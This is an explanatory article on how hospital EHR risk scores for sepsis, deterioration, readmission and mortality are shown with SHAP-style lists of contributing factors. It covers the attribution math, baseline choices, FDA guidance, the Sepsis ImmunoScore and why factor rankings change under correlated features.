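# Explaining risk predictions from electronic health records to clinicians with lists of contributing factors

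## What is a hospital risk score with listed factors, and why do hospitals show one?

A hospital risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular event within a particular time, such as sepsis in the next twelve hours or an unplanned return to the hospital within thirty days. A computer model calculates it from the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital record of measurements, diagnoses, orders, treatments and notes. Many hospitals show clinicians the score beside a short list of the items in the record that raised or lowered it most. Developers give several reasons for the list. The most ambitious is that doctors and nurses who can see what went into a score should be better able to notice when it is wrong.

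### From the chart to the alert

In an invented example, a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a hip repair. At 2 p.m. a nurse charts a heart rate of 112, a breathing rate of 24, a blood pressure of 98/56 and a temperature of 37.9°C. The laboratory has just reported a lactate of 2.9 millimoles per liter, and values above about 2 are high. Her creatinine, a marker of kidney function, has risen from 0.9 to 1.5 since admission. A junior doctor had ordered blood cultures at noon to check for infection.

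All of this is recorded in the EHR. Every fifteen minutes, software turns the newest values into features, the individual inputs to the model, such as her latest lactate, the change in her creatinine, her age, and whether anyone has ordered blood cultures in the past six hours. The model combines a hundred or so features into one score. Her score for sepsis is 18%, which is above the hospital's threshold of 10%, so an alert goes to the nurse's phone and the doctor's screen.

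Opening the alert brings up the contributing-factor display. The baseline is 4%, the score of the average patient on this ward. Her score is 14 points above the baseline: lactate adds 5, breathing rate 4, creatinine 3 and the blood culture order 3, while everything else together subtracts 1. Each of these numbers is a feature attribution. The most common kind is the SHAP value, which is calculated using a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. A patient's SHAP values add up to the score minus the baseline, as these do.

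Suppose the patient is bleeding into her thigh and does not have sepsis. The alert is then wrong even though every line on the display is accurate, because blood loss also raises lactate, quickens breathing and injures the kidneys. A falling hemoglobin would reveal the bleeding, but it has little effect on a sepsis score, so it isn't listed. The blood culture order reflects a doctor's suspicion rather than a measurement of her body. A nurse reading the display might spot the problem, or might equally well see four good reasons to believe the alert.

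### Four predictions, four responses

Hospitals mostly use such scores for four outcomes, and the people who receive them have very different amounts of time to act. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. A sepsis alert typically goes to the bedside nurse and the responsible physician, who should examine the patient promptly and, if they still suspect sepsis, start antibiotics and fluids. Deterioration scores estimate the risk of cardiac arrest, emergency transfer to intensive care or death, usually within a day or so. They go to ward nurses or to a rapid response team (critical-care staff who go to patients whose condition is worsening), who are expected to assess the patient at the bedside and monitor them more closely.

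Around the time of discharge, case managers and discharge planners use readmission scores to decide which patients get a phone call, an early clinic appointment or a second look at their medication list. Mortality scores vary more in timeframe and use. In intensive care, they indicate how sick a patient is by estimating the risk of death over the coming days or weeks. Elsewhere, they may cover the coming months and prompt a physician or palliative care team to ask the patient what care they would want. A discharge planner has time to study the factors listed with a score, but a nurse responding to a sepsis alert may look at them for only a few seconds.

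### Counting right and wrong alerts

Suppose the sepsis model runs on 1,000 ward patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The figures are again invented.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| No alert | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event that the model flags, here 35 of 50, or 70%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 35 of 130, or 27%. Nearly three in four alerts are false, and staff who get that many false alarms tend to become less attentive to all alerts, which is called alert fatigue.

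Published studies usually lead with a third measure, the AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The patients in the table form 47,500 such pairs (50 times 950), and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the model ranked about 40,400 of them correctly. The AUROC is a useful summary of a model, but a nurse can learn little from it about whether a particular alert is correct. If the model were moved to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and it still flagged 70% of those with sepsis and 10% of those without, the AUROC could stay the same while the PPV dropped to about 7%, with 7 true alerts and 99 false ones.

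AUROC also tends to fall when a model is tested on data from elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 models that predict outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. One of the better-tested models, for patients whose lungs were also failing, had an AUROC of 0.812 on its training data and 0.714 on a separate database. Only 27 of the 75 studies reported a test on outside data, and only 38 reported calibration, meaning whether about 18 in 100 patients with a score of 18% go on to have the event.

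Because the model will be wrong about some patients, it matters how clinicians respond to both its correct and incorrect predictions. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. In the table, this means treating the 35 patients who were correctly flagged, deciding not to treat the 95 who were wrongly flagged after assessing them properly, and still finding the 15 the model missed. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, either by giving antibiotics to some of the 95 or by watching the 15 less closely because no alert appeared. A factor list that appears only with an alert cannot help those 15.

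### Trust, checking and action

People who favor showing the factors have four distinct purposes in mind, and they often run them together.

Trust is the reason clinicians themselves give for showing the factors. In the workshops and pilot study behind *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians found that explanations of single cases helped them trust a model, particularly when the leading features matched what they already knew. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician expected a blood marker of heart strain to matter most and liked that the SHAP chart showed this, saying, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another participant did not know what a SHAP value was. But a match with expectations is weak evidence that a particular prediction is right. The bleeding patient's list would easily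 have matched them too. If a display raises trust in all alerts, staff will act on more of the 35 true ones and also on more of the 95 false ones.

Helping clinicians check the prediction is an opposing aim, because the display then succeeds when it leads a clinician not to follow the score. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, argue that explanations make it easier to find flaws in what a model has learned. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) also lists detecting bias and judging reliability among the benefits. These hopes are reasonable, but Mesinovic and colleagues also warn that explanations have no performance guarantees, and that judging a model's decisions by them alone may add another source of error. A questionnaire can show whether clinicians trust a display, but finding out whether they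 catch errors with it takes an experiment that includes wrong predictions.

Hospitals also hope the factors will suggest what to do. This appeals most for readmission, where staff have time to act and several services to offer. For example, *Forecasting Patient Early Readmission from Irish Hospital Discharge Records* uses SHAP to show which earlier diagnoses may influence a patient's return. Staff can change some listed factors, such as a missing follow-up visit, but not others, such as age or past admissions. Even when they can change a factor, its attribution measures how far it moved the score, not how changing it would affect the patient.

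### What the rules ask for

The remaining reason is regulation. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, although Mesinovic and colleagues point out that legal scholars disagree about whether this creates a right to an explanation. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's judgment without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

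FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document dated January 29, 2026, which replaced a version from three weeks earlier. In September, FDA still listed the January 29 version as final. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the AI topics at the top of the agency's agenda for the following year were generative AI and the lifecycle of AI-enabled devices.

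FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by stating who the software is for, which inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how they built and validated the algorithm and on what data. For each patient, the output should include relevant information and identify any missing or corrupted inputs, with the most decision-relevant material first to avoid overload. FDA names no explanation method and does not specifically ask for attributions. It comes closest when discussing a hypothetical tool for follow-up after mammograms, which fails the condition partly because clinicians have no information "to understand the key variables that influenced the recommendations." A factor list would partly address that objection, but not FDA's further objection that clinicians cannot tell whether the training data resemble their own patients.

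Adding a list of factors also does not exempt software for urgent alerts from device regulation. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion, which it expects to get worse under time pressure. It distinguishes errors of commission (following bad advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt came), which correspond to the 95 and the 15 in the table.

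Software that detects sepsis from patient information and raises an alert is a device, and so is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration. FDA treats some mortality scores differently from others. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on a planning tool that estimates 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant from established clinical information. It does intend to enforce them when a tool predicts in-hospital death from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate escalation. A National Law Review commentary on the early January version observed that "time-critical" could cover a great many health care settings.

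FDA can still clear risk-prediction software that it regulates as a medical device. In May 2026, Bayesian Health announced FDA clearance for its sepsis-flagging software, which *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, in Health IT Outcomes, describes as a first for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. Still, FDA's position is a problem for anyone who hopes that listed factors will work as a safety check on urgent alerts, because the agency assumes that clinicians will not have time to use them that way. Experiments could prove that assumption wrong.

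### How common SHAP is, and how rarely anyone tests it

The broadest recent survey is Mesinovic and Zhu's *Clinical XAI* (2026), a tutorial review of 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). They found that the most popular approach for models that use tabular health records was SHAP on top of tree ensembles, which are models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. SHAP is a post hoc explanation here, meaning that developers calculate it after training, for a model too complicated to read directly. An earlier survey of 89 publications by Mesinovic and colleagues tabulates 23 health-record studies, 16 of which used SHAP. The true share was probably higher, because the table omits papers that repeated a combination of model and method already in it.

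Explanation methods are used less consistently outside such surveys, which select for them. Of the 75 intensive-care sepsis models that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 64 had an explanation method, most often SHAP. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* reports explanation methods in 56 surgical studies, or 29.5%. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reports them in only 16 of 169 kidney disease studies, seven of which used SHAP.

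Far fewer studies test what the explanations do for clinicians. Mesinovic and Zhu sort evaluations by what they examine: whether the explanation agrees with medical knowledge, whether experts have reviewed it, whether it affects decisions, how it fits into clinical work, and how patients receive it. Only a minority of papers reported any validation involving clinicians. In the 2023 survey, 7 of the 23 health-record studies had some clinical check of the explanations, usually by clinicians already on the project. Mazza and colleagues found that few of the sepsis studies connected explanations to treatment decisions or clinician behavior. They also found that most ranked features for the whole model, but a bedside display needs a list for each patient.

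Mesinovic and Zhu propose agreement with medical knowledge plus expert review as the minimum standard, and effects on the accuracy, time and confidence of decisions as the next level. This would improve on current practice, but a list could meet the minimum without helping clinicians catch errors. Lactate, breathing rate and creatinine are all textbook signs of sepsis, so an expert panel would probably have approved the list for the woman with the bleeding hip.

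Some developers acknowledge that they have not tested whether explanations affect clinicians' decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* added SHAP to its models for patients with atrial fibrillation, and states that it did not evaluate how clinicians understand or use the output, or whether the models change decisions. *Development and external evaluation of an interpretable machine-learning model for early prediction*, on organ failure in acute pancreatitis, describes a web application that returns a risk estimate with an individual explanation. Four clinicians gave informal feedback on the application, but the study recorded no clinical decisions.

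## How is each factor's contribution calculated?

A contributing-factor display divides the difference between a patient's score and the baseline among the features. This is simple if each feature adds the same number of points for every patient, but in most complex models the number varies. For example, a fast heart rate may add little to the score unless lactate is also high. Someone then has to choose a rule for dividing the points that the two signs produce together, and different rules give different lists.

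### Two signs and 35 points

Suppose a hypothetical sepsis model uses only two features, high lactate and a fast heart rate. It predicts a risk of 5% for a patient with neither sign, 15% with high lactate only, 10% with a fast heart rate only, and 40% with both. The risk for a patient with both signs is 35 percentage points above the 5% baseline. High lactate alone adds 10 of those points and a fast heart rate alone adds 5. The other 20 appear only when the signs occur together.

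An obvious way to measure each sign's contribution is to replace its value with an average one, leave everything else alone, and see how far the score drops. The average patient in this model has neither sign, so this removes the sign. Without the high lactate, the score falls from 40% to 10%, a drop of 30 points. Without the fast heart rate, it falls to 15%, a drop of 25. The two drops add up to 55 points, although the score rose by only 35, because the method counts the 20 shared points twice. Developers at Johns Hopkins used a replacement method of this kind in their sepsis alerts.

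SHAP avoids double counting by using Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

| Order | Lactate | Heart rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 | 35 |
| Heart rate first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 35 |
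| Average | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Each sign keeps the points it produces alone and gets half of the shared 20.

### The formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP values and gave the general rule for any number of features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

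Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features. S is any group of features that leaves out i, including the empty group. f(S) is the score when the model is given the patient's values only for the features in S, so the term in square brackets is the change in score when feature i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. (An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature. Each case has a weight of one half, which gives the averages in the table.

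In symbols, the additivity property is:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i} \phi_i$$

Here f(x) is the patient's score and φ₀ is the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and add two other requirements. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. If developers change a model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its attribution must not fall. Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet all three requirements.

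That proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to the replacement method, but it only concerns how the score is divided among the factors. It does not show whether the score is right or whether lactate has anything to do with this patient's illness. It also assumes that f(S) has already been defined, which can be done in several ways.

A single number per feature also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from features acting together. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) address this in *Explainable AI for Trees* with SHAP interaction values. In the sepsis example, these would be 10 points for lactate, 5 for heart rate and 20 for the pair. In their model of long-term mortality, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more in younger people than in older ones. An ordinary list would show a different number beside "blood pressure" for the two groups, without showing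 that age was the reason.

### Leaving a feature out

Most models cannot run with a blank input, so the score based on lactate alone needs a definition. Usually, the software keeps the patient's own lactate, fills in the heart rate from a reference patient and runs the model. It repeats this for many reference patients and averages the scores.

Lundberg and Lee's definition calls for filling in the other values from patients whose lactate is similar to hers. The average prediction over such patients is hard to estimate, so they list a common shortcut: treat the features as independent and use values from any patient. Developers call the result interventional SHAP. When features are correlated, this shortcut can produce combinations of values that no real patient has.

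### TreeSHAP and sampling

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes two practical obstacles. Those averages are hard to estimate efficiently, and the number of groups grows very quickly with the number of features. Two features form 4 groups, 22 form about 4.2 million, and 100 form more than 10³⁰, which is too many for any hospital computer to work through.

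TreeSHAP avoids this problem for models made of decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as "is lactate above 2?", in which each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. To score a patient with some features missing, TreeSHAP follows the patient's branch at each question about a known feature. At a question about a missing feature, it follows both branches and averages their results, weighting each by the number of training patients who followed it.

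Repeating this for every group would still be impractical. So the algorithm goes through the tree once, tracking the proportion of all possible groups that would follow each branch. It tracks these proportions separately for each group size because the weights in the formula depend on size. At each leaf, it can then credit every feature on the path. Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sum of the values for each tree, so the software runs the algorithm on each tree and adds the results.

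One of the models that Lundberg and colleagues explain predicts kidney failure from 333 features, using 2,300 trees at most five questions deep. The work grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth, which comes to under 2 million here. This is far less work than going through every group of the 333 features, because the number of groups has 101 digits.

An older shortcut for trees credited features in only the order in which they appear in the tree. In the sepsis example, that would give lactate 10 points if it came first and 30 if it came second, for the same patient and the same score. Lundberg and colleagues found this method strongly biased by a feature's position in the tree.

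Each version of TreeSHAP is exact only for the averages it uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that the interventional version gives exact answers for a chosen set of reference patients. The version described above, which takes its weights from the tree, gives a biased estimate of the average over similar patients. Two hospitals could therefore both report "SHAP values from TreeSHAP" for the same model and show different numbers.

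For other kinds of model, developers can estimate the values by Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, the software draws a random order of the features and a random reference patient. It replaces the reference patient's values with the real patient's in that order, and records how much the score changes when it replaces lactate. It then averages these changes over many rounds. In the two-sign example, each round gives lactate either 10 or 30 points with equal probability, so the average of 100 rounds will typically be within a point or so of the true value of 20. Four times as many rounds would halve the typical error.

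With a real model, the reference patient also varies, which adds noise. If the software samples separately for each feature, the estimates may not add up exactly to the gap unless it corrects them. Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted regression to the sampled groups and reaches similar accuracy with fewer model runs.

### Integrated Gradients

Some hospital models are neural networks, whose scores change smoothly as the inputs change. For these, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposes Integrated Gradients, which moves all the features at once instead of switching them one by one:

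$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The method follows a straight line from a baseline patient x′ to the real patient x as α rises from 0 to 1. At each point it measures the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when only feature i changes slightly. The feature's attribution is its average gradient multiplied by its total change from x′ to x. These attributions also add up to the real patient's score minus the baseline patient's score, a property called completeness.

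Integrated Gradients contributions can differ from Shapley values. In the sepsis example, the method raises lactate and heart rate together from normal (0) to the patient's level (1). If the shared 20 points grow in proportion to lactate times heart rate, Integrated Gradients gives lactate 20 points and heart rate 15, the same as the Shapley values. If they grow in proportion to lactate squared times heart rate, it gives 23.3 and 11.7. The Shapley values with a normal patient as the baseline are still 20 and 15, because they depend only on the risks at the four combinations of normal and patient levels, which haven't changed.

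Completeness holds for any path, not only a straight line, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a different one. With health records, points along the path can also be unrealistic, such as a patient with half a blood culture order. The method does not work for ordinary decision trees, because their scores jump at each threshold and are flat in between, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

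### Compared with whom?

Changing the baseline can change the list even if the patient and the model stay the same. Suppose the reference patient in the two-sign example has a fast heart rate, as many people do just after surgery. The baseline then becomes 10%, lactate gets all of the remaining 30 percentage points, and heart rate gets none.

*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) gives the example of an older man with a high predicted risk of death. Comparing him with the general population attributes his risk mainly to his age and sex, which is correct but of little use to his doctor. The paper argues that men over 60 are a more relevant comparison. A follow-up, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), tested this by replacing his features with the average values of older men, starting with the features ranked most important.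 Rankings based on similar people did substantially better than rankings based on the general population, although using older men's averages in the test favors the former.

The reference values can also be too close to the person's own. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that most attributions then shrink to zero unless the model is strongly curved near those values. Developers sometimes instead use a reference patient whose inputs are all zero. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that this always gives an attribution of zero to any yes-or-no feature whose answer is "no". For example, the lack of a follow-up visit, coded as 0, could never appear on the list, however much it raised the score.

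*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. A display should therefore tell the clinician who the comparison group is, because the meaning of "raises risk" depends on whether the patient is compared with all inpatients or only with those whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

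### Points or log-odds

Many models, including most boosted trees (which add up the outputs of trees trained one after another), calculate a sum in log-odds and then convert it to a probability. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50% and negative below that.

In log-odds, the predicted risk for the patient with both signs rises from −2.94 to −0.41, or by 2.54 before rounding. The Shapley values are 1.50 for lactate and 1.04 for heart rate. Lactate's share of the rise is 59%, close to its 57% share in points. But the combination of the two signs produces only 23% of the rise in log-odds, compared with 57% of the rise in points. Whether the signs act mostly together or mostly separately therefore depends on the scale.

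With two features and one reference patient, the list has the same order whether contributions are measured in percentage points or log-odds, but with three or more features the order can differ. A rise from 1% to 4% is 3 points and 1.4 in log-odds, while a rise from 40% to 50% is 10 points but only 0.4 in log-odds. A feature that affects the prediction mainly in low-risk combinations of features will therefore rank higher in log-odds than in points, and the reverse is true for high-risk combinations.

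Log-odds attributions are a poor match for a percentage score because the clinician cannot add them up to reach it. Lundberg and colleagues state that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for a nonlinear transformation of the score, such as the conversion from log-odds to a percentage. The software has to redo the calculation on the scale that the clinician will see. Their slower version of TreeSHAP does this by comparing the patient with one reference patient at a time.

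### The Sepsis ImmunoScore

FDA (2024) authorized the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, in an order dated April 2. A clinician requests the score once, like a laboratory test, for a patient with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order, so it does not run as a continuous alarm. FDA lists over-reliance among the risks and requires Prenosis to provide the information users need to interpret the score, but it does not require feature attributions. The technical account is in the agency's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces on its website.

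The model uses up to 22 inputs: age, six vital signs and 15 blood tests. Twelve are compulsory. If any of the other ten is missing, the software estimates it from the inputs it has. A random forest then averages the outputs of 1,000 decision trees, which are trained on different samples of patients. A further step adjusts that average to give a score from 0 to 100.

The software estimates the SHAP values from 100 Monte Carlo rounds with a fixed seed, so it uses the same "random" draws every time. The same inputs always give the same list. The values still contain sampling error, but for the same inputs that error is identical on every run.

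The baseline is the average score of the 2,366 patients in the training data, all of whom had a blood culture order. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues report in *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* that 32% of them had sepsis within 24 hours, so the baseline is probably near 32. A patient with a score of 20 falls in the "medium" category, which the display describes as "sepsis possible". Yet her attributions would total about −12, so the factors lowering her risk would outweigh those raising it.

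The screen has separate lists for parameters that increase the risk, parameters that decrease it and parameters that were unavailable. Red and green bars show the size of each contribution. In a sample screen in the decision summary, a patient has a score of 92. Seven parameters raise it, starting with a breathing rate of 63 and a systolic blood pressure of 77, and four lower it, including a white cell count of 11.5. Many laboratories would call that count slightly high, which is often a sign of infection, but it is probably unremarkable among people whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

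Albumin is listed as unavailable, but the score still uses an estimate of it. Bhargava and colleagues' chart for the training patients shows that estimated values get SHAP values too, so the bars under "increasing" and "decreasing" may not account for the whole gap.

The screen also shows each parameter's value and when it was collected, which may be as useful for catching errors as the bars. For vital signs, the model uses the worst reading from the previous six hours. A breathing rate of 63 is extraordinarily high for an adult, so a nurse who sees it at the top of the list may well count again and could find that the score was based on a wrong reading.

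The FDA's summary cautions that an abnormal value may show a small contribution because other features contribute more. It also says the bars are meant to explain the calculation, not how much clinical weight a finding deserves. The score is not a probability either. Of the validation patients with scores between about 67 and 87, 42% had sepsis. A ten-point bar therefore represents ten points of the score, not ten percentage points of actual risk.

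### What a short list leaves out

The decision summary also ranks all 22 inputs by the total size of their SHAP values in the validation patients, ignoring plus and minus signs. Procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, comes first, followed by breathing rate, platelets, systolic blood pressure and blood urea nitrogen (a measure of kidney function). These five make up 47% of the total, and the first ten make up 74%. A display that showed only these five inputs for every patient would therefore leave out more than half of the total. Showing each patient's five largest inputs would capture more, but not all of it.

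The bottom of this ranking helps explain the warning about abnormal values. Temperature is 15th, lactate 16th, heart rate 20th and white cell count last, with about 1% of the total. Doctors learn all four as signs of sepsis. A patient could have a clearly raised lactate that never reaches a top-five list, and her nurse might conclude that the model had not accounted for it, even though the model may have drawn much the same information from other tests. Lactate is also one of the optional inputs, so for some patients the model has only an estimate.

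Truncating the list also means that the contributions shown no longer add up to the total. For the woman with the hip repair in the earlier example, the four listed features added 15 points and the rest together subtracted 1. The remaining features may all have been close to their usual values, or some may have raised the score by 9 points while others lowered it by 10. In the second case, her record contains strong evidence against sepsis, but the list of the top four features would look the same.

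A display can easily reduce the problem by showing the baseline, at least the largest factors that lower the risk, and a line for "all other factors" that gives their total upward and downward effects separately. A clinician who suspects a false alarm most needs to see the factors that lower the risk, and a list of "top reasons for high risk" omits them. The ImmunoScore's separate list is better in this respect, though the sample screen shows only 12 of the 22 inputs.

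### Testing the numbers and the readers

Clinicians can learn to read the ImmunoScore's bars. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed the screen to 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, who interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. All 30 preferred the version with SHAP values. The usability test that FDA reviewed also had 30 clinicians, who had trained on the screen beforehand and could consult the manual. The main outcomes reported by Watson and colleagues, correct reading and a self-reported gain in understanding, don't measure whether the clinicians could recognize a wrong score.

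FDA's summary also describes a test of the SHAP values themselves. Prenosis made 200 altered copies of each validation patient's inputs, adding random noise within accepted limits of measurement error, such as 15% for lactate, 4 breaths per minute for breathing rate and 1°C for temperature. It then recalculated the SHAP values and calculated an intraclass correlation for each feature. The correlation is close to 1 when differences between patients are much larger than those caused by noise, and 0.5 when the two are equally large. The target was above 0.90 for the ten most influential features and above 0.75 for the others, with none below 0.50.

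The top ten features all exceeded 0.90, and every other feature exceeded 0.75 except temperature, which stayed above 0.50. FDA attributes temperature's weaker result to the large amount of noise in the simulation. This explanation is fair because a one-degree error can make a normal temperature look like a fever.

FDA concludes that the SHAP values are "adequately reproducible and correct". The test is much better evidence that they are reproducible than that they are correct. An attribution can be stable under noise and still come from an unsuitable baseline or too few sampling rounds, and if the test kept the product's fixed seed, it would barely have detected sampling error. The correlations also describe one feature at a time, so two features with similar attributions could swap places on the screen from one copy to the next even if both had correlations above 0.90.

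## Would the same patient get the same list twice?

A patient whose condition is steady can get a different list of factors after the next set of observations, after the hospital retrains the model, or after a developer switches explanation methods, even if the risk score barely changes. This happens mainly because many entries in a health record carry nearly the same information, so there are several equally good ways to divide credit for the score among them.

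### Two kidney tests, one score

Creatinine and urea are waste products that build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they usually rise together. Suppose a patient's creatinine and urea are both two standard deviations above average, and two hypothetical models score the patient's risk. Model A's score is the number of standard deviations creatinine is above average. Model B's score is the average of that number and the same number for urea. Both models give this patient a score of 2. In a weighted sum like these, SHAP in its usual form gives each feature its weight times its distance from the average. Model A's list is therefore creatinine 2 and urea 0, while Model B's is creatinine 1 and urea 1.

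Both lists are correct. The models would score most patients almost identically, and a developer comparing their accuracy might have no reason to prefer either. Their scores differ when a patient's urea and creatinine results diverge. For example, bleeding in the stomach can raise urea while creatinine stays normal. A patient with average creatinine and urea two standard deviations above average scores 0 on Model A and 1 on Model B. A doctor might take Model A's list to mean that the patient's urea is normal or that urea has no bearing on the risk, but the list supports neither conclusion.

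### Credit for a test the model never used

These attributions are marginal Shapley values, the same thing as the interventional SHAP described earlier, which fills in missing values from any reference patient. Conditional Shapley values fill them in only from patients who resemble this one on the features already known.

Suppose the two tests have a correlation of 0.8. Patients whose urea is two standard deviations above the mean then have creatinine 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, on average. Adding urea first raises Model A's expected score from 0 to 1.6, while adding it after creatinine changes nothing. Urea's conditional attribution is the average of these two changes, 0.8, and creatinine gets the remaining 1.2. Model B's attributions stay at 1 and 1. The two models' lists are now more alike, but Model A's list includes urea as a contributing factor even though the model doesn't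 use it.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake. In their example, two yes-or-no features always match and the model copies the first. For a "yes", conditional values give each feature 0.25, while marginal values give the first 0.5 and the second 0. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however creatinine and urea are linked in the body. Measuring one input's effect therefore means setting that input and leaving the others distributed as they were, which is how marginal values work.

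Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) take the opposite view in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. They warn that treating features as independent can produce very wrong explanations, even for a simple linear model. When only some of a patient's features are known, the guess at her score with the smallest expected squared error is the average score of patients who are similar on those features, so they extend Kernel SHAP to estimate that average.

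Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that both versions have serious problems. Marginal values can rely on impossible patients, such as one whose mean blood pressure is higher than her systolic pressure. The training data contain no such patient, yet the model's output for her affects the list. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness to build models that discriminate against real people while their explanations look fair.

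Conditional values require a second model of how all the features relate to each other, and they depend on which features the developer counts. In the two-sign sepsis model, lactate had 20 points and a fast heart rate had 15. Suppose the developer adds the pulse from a finger sensor, which always matches the heart rate, and every patient's score stays the same. Lactate now comes after at least one heart-rate reading in two-thirds of the possible orders, up from half, so it is credited with the shared points more often. Its conditional value rises to 23.3, while the two heart-rate inputs get 5.8 each, or 11.7 together, so neither looks very important.

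For catching errors, the marginal version seems more useful. A nurse who suspects that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples needs to know which results the score depends on. With Model A, a wrong creatinine would distort the score and a wrong urea would make no difference, but the conditional list would make both appear to matter. The conditional version is easier to defend as a measure of how much knowing each result would change our estimate of the score.

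### After retraining

Chance can determine whether a hospital ends up with something like Model A or Model B. In boosted trees, the first tree may split on creatinine or on urea, depending on the random seed. The test used first captures most of the information the two share, and later trees can use only what remains. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that in a simplified model of boosting, the first feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other, where ρ is their correlation. The ratio is 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and 5.3 at 0.9. Another training run can reverse which feature gets the larger share. Random forests, which train their trees independently, divide the credit much more evenly.

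Caraker and colleagues also prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated), no method can produce a ranking that is at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it places every feature above or below every other. Collinear features allow equally good models that rank them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking has to match whichever model the hospital trained, so it reverses if retraining produces a model with the opposite order. A ranking that stays the same must either contradict one of the models or leave the features tied, which makes it incomplete. A computer has checked the proof in the Lean language.

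Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had unstable rankings. Those rankings were for whole models, averaged over many people. They also show that lists for individual patients are, on average, at least as unstable under ordinary conditions, because averaging over people smooths out some of the variation.

Some clinical studies have found much steadier rankings. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compared the top ten SHAP features across changes in the training data, including the removal of a whole intensive-care unit. Its most consistent model had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* resampled 165 training cases 100 times, and each of its five leading factors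 was in the top five at least 98 times.

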